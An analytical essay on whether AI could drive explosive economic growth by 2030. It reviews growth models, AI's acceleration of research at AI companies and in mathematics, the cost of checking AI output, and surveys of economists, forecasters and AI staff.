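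Anthropic's model doesn't include cyberattacks, so it can't be used to test the fourth assumption. The weaknesses in encryption that AI companies announced in December make that assumption harder to take for granted. On the fifth assumption, faster research accounts for less than 1 percent of extra productivity in the model by 2030, so the model reaches double digits without an explosion in technology.

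### Adding AI workers like machines

Some economists think models of tasks and cost savings leave out the most important factor. Raising and educating a worker takes about two decades, but a company can add another AI worker by buying more chips. The income from those chips can then pay for more chips.

Suppose labour earns 60 percent of income, as in Anthropic's model. In a standard model, doubling the number of machines then raises output by only about a third, because the number of workers hasn't changed. If AI could do all the work, doubling the investment would double both the machines and the workers, and so double output. The economy's growth rate would then be

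growth = *i* × *y* − *d*

where *i* is the share of output that people invest, *y* is the annual output from each dollar of capital and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose people invest 25 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out. If each dollar of capital produces 29 cents a year, as it does in Anthropic's model without AI, growth is only about 2 percent. It reaches 10 percent if each dollar produces 60 cents, and 30 percent if it produces $1.40. Full automation therefore isn't enough for explosive growth. AI workers also have to be cheap for what they produce.

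*GATE* (2025) describes a much more detailed model by Epoch AI, which simulates how investment in chips and algorithms leads to automation, and how the resulting output pays for more investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do just 30 percent of economically useful tasks. For growth to exceed 30 percent a year, AI must be able to do 50 to 70 percent of them. These results surprised Potlogea and Ho because GATE includes bottlenecks between tasks. Its usual setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, so the bottlenecks are slightly weaker than in Anthropic's model.

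A more conservative version of the model assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, that investors are unsure how far automation can go, and that people cannot move to other tasks. In this version, growth was still 12 percent when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

GATE's near-term predictions are much less convincing. Its usual settings give economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 60 times the total capital spending of five large technology companies that year. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, since AI could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. But investors had good reason to seek profits of that size, so a more likely explanation for the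 gap is that the model leaves out serious obstacles.

GATE doesn't explicitly model one such obstacle, diffusion, and it leaves out the robots needed for physical work. It also omits factors that could speed up growth, such as rising total factor productivity. GATE is useful evidence that ordinary bottlenecks between tasks don't rule out explosive growth, but it provides little reason to expect such growth by 2030.

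*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, also uses a model in which companies can copy AI workers, but its results are less extreme. It reports many simulations of 2025 to 2045 with different inputs. With AI only as a tool, annual growth was about 0.2 percentage points above normal. With AI agents that could replace people, it averaged 4 to 6 percent, though a few simulations with enormous growth pulled up the average. In about 2 percent of all simulations, the economy with agents grew more slowly, because the agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The number of agents that a given amount of computing power could run was one of the two inputs that mattered most, which is consistent with the simple formula.

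### The cost of checking

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) doubts that AI will raise productivity growth even as much as the computer boom did. He argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. A spreadsheet calculates correctly even if someone enters the wrong numbers, and a document found online is the same as the library's copy. But AI can produce a convincing legal argument that cites fictional cases, so someone who knows the law has to check it. Frey calls this burden a "verification tax".

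Frey gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, whose emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court contained invented citations. The opposing lawyers found the mistakes after the firm's review missed them. Checking will matter more as AI agents start to move money and change databases, because a mistake can do damage before anyone reads the output.

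Suppose a lawyer takes an hour to write a memo, and AI can draft it instantly for almost nothing. The lawyer works three times as fast if checking and correcting the draft takes 20 minutes, but only 1.5 times as fast if it takes 40. A better model helps only if its drafts need less checking. The 57 percent productivity gain in Anthropic's substantial scenario leaves about 38 minutes for checking, which seems achievable for many kinds of work. The extreme scenario leaves 27 minutes, but it also assumes that AI does nine-tenths of its work without a person, so a need for regular human checking would conflict with that scenario much more directly.

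Frey's argument is weakest where computers can do the checking, as with software tests and formal proofs. People's work needs checking too. A senior lawyer would have read a junior's memo anyway, so only the extra time spent checking AI's work counts against it. Part of Frey's evidence is also out of date, because it comes from METR's first trial of programmers, which used early-2025 tools. The need for checking is a good reason to expect smaller gains in law, medicine and finance than in programming, but it doesn't establish that AI will raise productivity less than computers did.

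Frey also warns that firms that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts will eventually run short of people who can recognise a mistake. Employers have already cut back on hiring young people in occupations exposed to AI, though AI may be only part of the reason. The cutback would do little harm by 2030, because someone who started work in 2022 will have eight years of experience by then. The shortage would come later in the 2030s, when firms need experienced staff they never trained.

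## Whether AI that does research would speed up everything else

Most economic models rely on assumptions about how capable AI will become and how quickly people will adopt it. The strongest argument against slow adoption is that AI itself could change both. AI companies would use AI to build better AI, which would make discoveries in science and engineering. The resulting technology would then remove the delays that slow adoption, perhaps by replacing clinical trials with simulations or using robots to build power stations. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues trace this idea to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".

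To transform the economy by 2030 in this way, AI would have to speed up AI research, then research in other fields, then the deployment of what that research produces. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before it.

### Research inside AI companies

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The share had been 80 percent in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

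The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of progress, because much of that code may be for extra tests and charts that nobody would have made by hand.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but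 did none of it fully autonomously.

An obvious weakness is that a company's model is rating its own importance. The rise from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change, because a task counts only once AI leads it rather than collaborates on it. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. If the 26 percent led by AI took people no time while everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do only 35 percent more work.

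The measures of speed at Anthropic differ by even more.

| What changed at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Daily code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | Over 45-fold |
| Researchers' productivity, according to informal staff reports | 12-fold |
| Pace of improvement in its models, October 2026 compared with a year earlier | About 2-fold |

The first figure comes from the securities filing, and the other two come from METR's assessment, as summarised in O'Shei's *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026). The rows aren't strictly comparable because their starting points differ, but the pattern is what one would expect if something other than writing code limits research. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early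 Signs* (2026).

#### Chips and experiments

To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it. If the training takes two weeks, writing the program faster doesn't shorten it. Small experiments are faster, but a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still calls computing power the main bottleneck, according to 华尔街见闻's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*. He also says the checks OpenAI runs before training a large model now use as much computing power as training a whole model did 18 months ago. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so running more of them leaves fewer chips for their experiments.

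A rough formula indicates how tight this limit is. Suppose the pace of progress, with the number of chips held fixed, rises with researchers' productivity *p* as

pace = *p*^*a*

METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. If AI by itself made progress 1.7 times as fast, and did so by making researchers 12 times as productive, then *a* is about 0.21, and each doubling of their productivity speeds up progress by only 16 percent. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If it made researchers only 4 times as productive, *a* is about 0.38, and each doubling speeds up progress by 30 percent. Even then, researchers would have to become about 400 times as productive to make progress ten times as fast with the same chips.

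The formula would be too pessimistic if AI learned to choose better experiments, because the same chips would then produce more useful results. Anthropic has tested this on difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's choice of what to do next matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This skill probably matters more to the argument than the amount of code AI writes, but two measurements at one company can't establish a trend.

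People's time is the other limit. Checking code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to increase less than the amount of code or the number of experiments.

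AI is clearly speeding up AI research, and a doubling of its pace is a lot in an industry that was already moving fast. But a one-time doubling is different from an explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next by more than the last one did, and nobody has yet shown that an explosion is happening.

### Mathematics and the laboratory sciences

Mathematics should be the easiest field for AI to speed up, because mathematicians need no patients or laboratories and a computer can check a proof written in the right form. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four. These results are what one would expect if physical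 work is the main obstacle in other fields.

Mathematicians and AI are now solving famous problems at a rate of 64 a year, about 70 times as fast as people did over those 34 years. Counterexamples make up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade, even though some people had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding them. They suspected this because a long search may turn up the one case needed to disprove a conjecture.

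Mathematics as a whole has probably not become 70 times as fast. AI companies have good reason to try their best models on famous problems, and at the current rate the other 68 on the list would last only about 13 months. A count of solved problems also leaves out the work mathematicians do in developing theories and deciding which questions are worth asking. Still, the count is the best evidence that research can speed up enormously once AI can do nearly all of its steps.

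Few other sciences are in that position. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. The study concludes that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking.

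A laboratory that thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten might, with AI, think of 15 and have time to test 11. Its backlog would grow by four a month, but it would produce only 10 percent more results. The extra ideas would still help, because the laboratory could test the 11 most promising instead of everything it thought of. How much that helps depends on how well scientists or AI can recognise a promising idea before testing it.

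If these scientists work 45 hours a week, saving seven would let them do about 18 percent more. That would be a real gain, but tiny compared with the one in mathematics. The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate. Automated laboratories, where robots run experiments day and night, could narrow the gap with mathematics, but cells still take days to grow and a metal part takes months to show signs of wear.

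### Why ideas get harder to find

Economists have a standard way to work out what faster research would do for growth. In semi-endogenous growth models, technology improves because people do research, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Growth therefore continues only if research effort keeps increasing. In the version that Korinek and colleagues use,

growth rate of ideas = *ν* × *R* / *A*^2.86

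where *A* is the stock of ideas, *R* is research effort and *ν* is a constant. The stock of ideas is measured by how productive it makes workers, and the exponent comes from historical data on research and productivity. Once the stock has doubled, keeping up the same growth rate takes 2^2.86, or about 7.3, times as much research. Without AI, Korinek and colleagues assume that research effort has to grow by about 4.8 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1.67 percent.

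Suppose research effort in every field suddenly doubles and stays at twice what it would otherwise have been. The stock of ideas at first grows twice as fast, but its growth slows as new ideas become harder to find. If firms use every new idea immediately and invest enough to benefit from it, the formula gives the following gains in workers' productivity.

| Research effort | Gain after 4 years | Eventual gain |
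|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 6% | 27% |
| 10 times as high | 39% | 124% |
| 100 times as high | 176% | 400% |

Growth of 10 percent a year through 2030 would therefore take a tenfold increase in research effort across the whole economy, starting now. The scientists' seven hours might allow an increase of 18 percent, which would raise productivity by only about 1 percent over four years.

These figures also assume that ten times as many researchers achieve ten times as much. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide research into tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Ten teams can test ten battery materials side by side, but they can't start on the next design until they know which material worked. If ten times as many researchers achieved only what 3.2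 times as many would with no duplication, and the formula were adjusted to fit the same history, the four-year gain would fall from 39 to about 13 percent.

#### Why the effect is small in Anthropic's model

Automated research does very little by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' model. In their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger at the start of 2030 than it would have been without AI. In the model, research's share of GDP rises from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030 with or without AI, so AI raises research effort only by making the economy larger. When GDP ends up 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, research effort does too. An increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of the increase in research effort comes near the end of the period, and its benefits take decades to build up.

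The model by Korinek and colleagues can't represent a world in which AI transforms research before it transforms shops and offices, which is roughly what has happened in mathematics. It also sets AI's future abilities in advance for each scenario, so a discovery makes people more productive but never lets AI take over another task. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their estimate of research's effect a likely lower bound. The estimate is small largely because of how they built the model, so it is weak evidence that automated research would do little.

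### How research could make growth explode

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing feedbacks. Its model divides research into fields such as software and computer hardware, and progress in one helps the others. Better software makes the AIs that do research more capable, so they design better chips, which run more of these AIs. Higher economic output also pays for more chips and more research.

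*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains how research would speed up growth once companies can buy AI workers like machines. If AI can do every job, doubling the machines and the AI workers doubles output even with the same technology. The economy can then also spend twice as much on research, which eventually improves technology, so output more than doubles. Each doubling takes less time than the last until something outside the model stops the acceleration.

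Trammell and Korinek review a wide range of growth models and find that automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating only research would help but might not transform growth. The formula above helps explain why. If better ideas raised research effort in proportion, *R* would grow in line with *A*, so the growth rate would depend on *A* divided by *A*^2.86 and would fall as ideas accumulated. Research alone could cause explosive growth only if the exponent were below 1, meaning that doubling research effort would more than double the technology.

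Davidson and colleagues find that the exponents differ greatly between fields. Diminishing returns have been much weaker in computer hardware than elsewhere, so automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. Automating 13 percent of tasks in every field, including research, would be enough to cause explosive growth. For comparison, AI automates 9 percent of work by 2030 in Anthropic's substantial scenario and 27 percent in its extreme one.

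#### What the low threshold assumes

The 13 percent figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, at which slow human tasks don't limit output. With a lower elasticity, those tasks become bottlenecks, so each extra AI worker adds less and growth tapers off. The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti built such bottlenecks into a model and found that AI would raise output by only 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060, according to *Impact of AI on Science*.

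Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Anthropic's figure rose quickly, from 1 to 26 percent in six months, but it measures research at a software company, where AI faces the fewest obstacles. The equivalent figure for chip factories, which nobody publishes, matters more in the model.

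The returns to research are uncertain too. Economists estimated them from decades in which the number of researchers grew by a few percent a year, and the same returns may not hold if research effort grows tenfold in a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work both measuring those returns and testing whether the economy meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The financial feedback hasn't really started either. Investors are paying for most of the new chips because they expect profits later, whereas in the model the money comes from output that AI has already produced.

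Davidson and colleagues note that growth just above the threshold could take many decades to explode. In their fastest published example, growth becomes infinite within six years, assuming that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, and that there are no bottlenecks.

In the simplest process of this kind, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left. If growth starts at 3 percent with six years to go, it reaches 6 percent after three years, 9 percent after four and 18 percent after five. The simulation is more complicated, but in any such process most of the growth comes in the final years. Even if AI companies had fully automated software research by the end of 2026, which they haven't, growth on this path would be slightly below 10 percent at the end of 2030. The model gives strong reason to think explosive growth is possible, but little reason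 to expect it this decade.

### Trials, building sites and parliaments

If AI does make science and engineering much faster, it is still unclear whether the new technology would also shorten the steps that come after a discovery. There is much less evidence on this because no economy has yet had such a surge of discoveries, so most of what follows is reasoning from how these steps work.

AI could shorten clinical trials. It could search hospital records for suitable patients, which might save much of the two years that recruitment can take in a trial for a rare disease. It might also learn to predict the state of a patient's lungs at twelve months from a scan taken at three. But regulators would want proof that the prediction is reliable, which would require following some patients for the full year. The prediction would then save nine months in every later trial. Much of the benefit would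 come after 2030, because the first round of trials has to run at the old speed.

Construction has a similar problem. Robots that could build power stations and chip factories would remove one of the main limits on AI, but someone has to build the robots first. If a company had 10,000 general construction robots at the start of 2029 and doubled the number every six months, it would have 160,000 by the end of 2030. The American construction industry employs about 8 million people, so the robots would make little difference to how much the country builds, though they could matter a great deal on the few sites where AI companies used them. At the same pace, the robots would outnumber those 8 million workers by the end of 2033.

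Law-making is harder to speed up, because drafting usually takes little of the time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Governments and members of parliament spent most of those years negotiating its contents. When lawmakers agree, they can already act quickly. In March 2020, the United States enacted a pandemic relief law worth about $2 trillion two weeks after declaring a national emergency. AI can draft amendments and estimate their effects, but that won't settle disputes between people who want different things.

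#### Ways around the delays

Discoveries can sometimes make a slow step unnecessary. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, according to Davidson and colleagues. A company that needs more capable AI can therefore get some of the improvement from better software, without waiting for a new data centre. In medicine, AI might find that an approved drug also works for another disease. American doctors would already be allowed to prescribe it for that disease, although careful doctors would want a trial first.

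New software can also improve machines that people already own. A factory might install a better control program on its robots overnight, or a chemical plant might raise its output by changing the temperature. These improvements could spread within months, but the available equipment limits them. The world has a few million industrial robots and more than three billion workers, so even perfect software for every robot would leave most physical work to people.

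Timing is the main limit on the argument. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, and AI then needs another year before it can direct research in most other sciences, only 21 months would remain until the end of 2030. Some forecasters expect automated AI research in 2027, which would allow up to a year more. In that time a company can redesign its software several times and perhaps change how an existing factory makes a product, but it can't take a new drug from the laboratory through the usual trials, and it probably couldn't plan, build and start up a chip factory. Any boom that automated research causes by 2030 would therefore have to come almost entirely from software and from machines that already exist or are on order.

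## What economists, forecasters and AI staff expect

Models of AI and growth can produce almost any result, depending on their inputs. Another approach is to ask people who know the subject what they expect. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups detailed questions between October 2025 and February 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the paper in March 2026, and many of its authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

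| Group | Where the researchers found them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Research on AI, growth or technology, AI conferences, leading departments, lists of famous economists | 69 |
| AI company staff | Research and engineering teams at leading developers and well-funded start-ups | 27 |
| AI policy researchers | American think tanks | 25 |
| Superforecasters | People with excellent results in past forecasting tournaments | 38 |
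| General public | An online survey platform | 401 |

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to the survey, which took about eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Only 147 finished, and 121 of those met the entry criteria. People willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts may take AI more seriously than their colleagues do. Only two of the economists came from the list of Nobel laureates and other famous names. Most of the results combine company staff with policy researchers as "AI experts", so they are a poor guide to what company staff alone believe.

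### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

Everyone read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. The table gives a few of the examples.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of one-day jobs | Nearly all jobs of up to five days | No freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Rapid improvements to solar cells or fusion reactor parts | Years of research in months or even days |
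| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes | Do it as fast as most people in any American home | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

A capability counts only if AI can do the work about as reliably as a professional and costs no more to run than a professional's pay for the same amount of time. Under this demanding rule, most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index wouldn't count, because Fable 5 fails on about five in six. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that laws, customs or technical difficulties could delay its use.

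Respondents then estimated the probability that an expert panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, giving slow progress 45 percent and rapid progress 13 percent.

In February and early March 2026, researchers put the same scenarios to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that answers questions about AI every month. Its members thought rapid progress was more likely.

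| Median probability of rapid progress | Main survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 19% | 20% |

The two surveys recruited different people, which may explain part of the rise. A few months of fast progress may explain the rest, since LEAP's members all answered at the end of the main survey's five-month run or just after it.

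Both surveys ended before the AI results of autumn 2026. In the slow scenario, nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from human-run laboratories. This is no longer true of mathematics, so a 39 percent probability for that scenario now looks too high. But the panel in 2030 will also have to consider robots and driverless cars, which have improved much more slowly.

### Growth forecasts

The next table gives each group's median forecast of average annual growth in American GDP over two five-year periods.

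| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The paper's summary gives growth of "around 4%" under rapid AI progress. That figure combines forecasts from economists and AI experts, and it is for 2045–2049, not 2030.

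The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with. Those eight range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. Economists therefore seem to expect a modest boost, though the survey can't show how much of it they attribute to AI. When they explained why they didn't expect more, they most often mentioned how slowly electricity, cars and personal computers had raised productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and electricity.

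The growth forecasts for rapid progress are less cautious than they look because of the period they cover. The first period ends at the start of 2030, but the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030. The period also includes 2025, which was nearly or completely over when people answered. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year from 2025 to 2027, it must grow by 5.3 percent in both 2028 and 2029 to average 3.3 percent over the period, which would be faster than in any year of the 1990s boom.

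The economists' forecast for 2045–2049 is harder to understand. By then, AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical work would have existed for about 15 years, so slow diffusion is a much weaker reason to expect little extra growth in 2047 than in 2029. Growth might still be only 3.5 percent if governments restricted AI or people insisted on human services. It might also surge in the 2030s and then fade, but the survey didn't ask about the years in between. Or, as Karger and colleagues mention, the economists may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions.

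Forecasts for jobs are similarly moderate. Economists expect 5 percent unemployment at the start of 2030, or 6 percent if AI progress is rapid. Unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work, so the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one is more informative. Economists expect that share to fall from 62.6 percent in January 2025 to 61 percent by 2030, mostly because of ageing, or to 59.3 percent with rapid progress. It has not been that low for a whole year since the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

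### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham compared published growth forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", in a passage quoted by Karger and colleagues. On this view, someone who forecasts 2 percent growth and someone who forecasts 20 percent would mostly agree if they expected the same advances in AI.

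Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' growth forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of rapid AI progress, rather than how likely it is. Economists expect rapid progress to raise growth in 2025–2029 by about 1 percentage point compared with the other scenarios. If one economist gives it a 10 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent, that difference should therefore move their forecasts apart by only about 0.1 points. But even when economists all assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranges from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

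Karger and colleagues measured this for the whole group by dividing the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts. Variance measures how widely values are spread.

| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
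| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy's response is thus about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI. Both are small compared with the first row, so the safest conclusion is that individual economists are very unsure what growth will be, whatever AI can do.

The last row is so small partly because economists expect AI to have little effect. In the method that Karger and colleagues use,

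disagreement about AI = *v* × *g*²

where *v* is the variance of the probabilities that economists give to rapid progress, and *g* is how many points rapid progress adds to growth. If the probabilities typically differ from the average by 8 percentage points and *g* is 1, the result is 0.08² × 1², or 0.0064. The total variance is about 2.2, so this comes to 0.3 percent.

If economists believed that rapid progress would add 10 points to growth rather than 1, the same differences in probability would count for 100 times as much. Disagreement about AI would then be larger than today's disagreement about how the economy would respond. So Cunningham could be right about forecasters who expect capable AI to cause a boom, whose forecasts depend mainly on when it arrives. But whether such AI adds 1 point or 10 is a question about economics, so Karger and colleagues better explain why economists and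 AI insiders differ.

Their method has two weaknesses. First, it treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, although economists disagree most about which of those is more likely. The middle half of their estimates for the probability of slow progress ranged from 17 to 60 percent. A rough calculation suggests that including this disagreement would raise the last row from 0.3 to about 2 percent, still far below 16 percent. Second, respondents may have understood rapid progress differently. If one economist imagined AI that barely meets the description and another imagined AI far beyond it, the method would treat their disagreement as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this was uncommon, because most respondents who departed from the description did so in the same way, by assuming better software and worse robots.

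LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the probability that economists in the main survey did, but both groups' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5 percent.

### AI insiders and a bet against them

Cunningham also collected forecasts of growth between 2025 and 2035, which Moll and Imas cite as evidence that AI insiders commonly predict growth of 10 percent or more. They interpret Sholto Douglas's "economic doublings" as growth of 100 percent a year and note that Elon Musk endorsed the remark.

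The AI experts in the Chicago survey expected much lower growth. Their overall forecast for 2025–2029 was the same as the economists', and even with rapid progress they expected 3.7 percent. For 2045–2049, about a quarter of them forecast growth of 10 percent or more if progress was rapid. One reason for the difference may be that Cunningham's collection contains forecasts that people chose to publish, and someone who expects 3 percent growth has less reason to publish. The survey could have missed people with high forecasts, because it included only 27 company staff and few of those invited took part.

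Money may also affect what insiders say, because many own shares in their companies. Moll and Imas mention motivated reasoning but put more weight on the simpler explanation that people extrapolate from their surroundings to the whole economy. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, so someone who works there could easily overestimate how much AI has changed a hospital or a building site. An economist who uses AI mainly to edit papers could make the opposite mistake.

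Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, expects AI to become extremely good but to "make its way into the economy more slowly", according to NPR's report on Anthropic's economic model.

Moll and Imas would lose their bet on American growth if GDP per person, after inflation, rose by 15 percent or more in any year through 2033. The United States last grew that fast during the Second World War, when it was mobilising after a decade of depression. Even in the extreme scenario in Anthropic's economic model, where total GDP grows by 15.4 percent, GDP per person would grow by only about 15 percent.

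Moll and Imas show that they mean what they say by betting money on it. But if few people bet against them, that wouldn't prove that insiders privately agree with them. Someone who expects a boom and owns shares in AI companies would win the bet only in a boom, when their shares would already have made them rich, and could profit more by buying extra shares now.

### What American adults expect

For the study that contains Anthropic's model, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight mental tasks of increasing difficulty, how widely people would use it and how much more productive it would make them. They also asked whether AI would replace workers or help them, and how long people who lost their jobs would take to find new ones.

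Korinek and colleagues then put the median answers into their model. The results were close to the model's "substantial" scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is 8 percent higher than it would be without AI and employment in office and professional work is 4 percent lower. The 8 percent figure comes from the model, although NPR describes the average respondent as projecting a significant boost to growth.

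If growth without AI is 2 percent, a boost of that size implies average growth of about 3.6 percent over 2025–2029. The general public in the Chicago survey forecast 2.4 percent, and expected about 3.5 percent only if AI progress was rapid. The way the questions were asked probably explains much of this gap. People asked to extend a chart of past growth tend to forecast similar growth. People asked separate questions about AI's abilities and use may not notice that their answers together imply a boom.

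Neither method is clearly better. Asking about each step makes it harder for respondents to fall back on the historical average, but few people can judge how much AI would raise productivity on a typical task. The median answers to several questions, taken together, may also be a set of beliefs that hardly anyone holds. The survey is good evidence that Americans expect AI to become widely useful by 2030, but weak evidence about how fast the economy will grow.

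### How accurate forecasters have been

Forecasters have recently predicted AI capabilities poorly, and nearly all their errors were underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares predictions with about 18 months of results. Todd, a member of LEAP, includes his own forecasts, which were higher than most.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
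|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
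| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The event happened less than two years after the survey, 28 years earlier than forecast. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, according to Todd, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one success among the five prominent predictions it has settled. One of the four misses is Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025. At Anthropic, Claude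 had passed that share by September 2026, which fits the delay Todd describes fairly well. Both records are small and depend on which predictions someone chose to grade.

Forecasts about the economy have been much more accurate so far. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But this is weak evidence about 2030, because someone who predicts growth of about 2 percent every year will be right in most years but miss the start of any boom.

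Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who extended the trends in AI capability did well on technology because they took steady exponential growth seriously, but have a worse record on politics, culture and the economy. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly described chatbots that develop into agents but got most of its political and cultural predictions wrong. So the forecasters with the best record on AI have no comparable record on economic growth. Economists know more about growth, but they have never had to forecast it with a technology like AI.

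Economists in the Chicago survey expected AI to assist with 10.1 percent of American working hours at the start of 2030, a forecast that already looks too low. By a similar measure, the share was 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach about 15 percent by the start of 2030.

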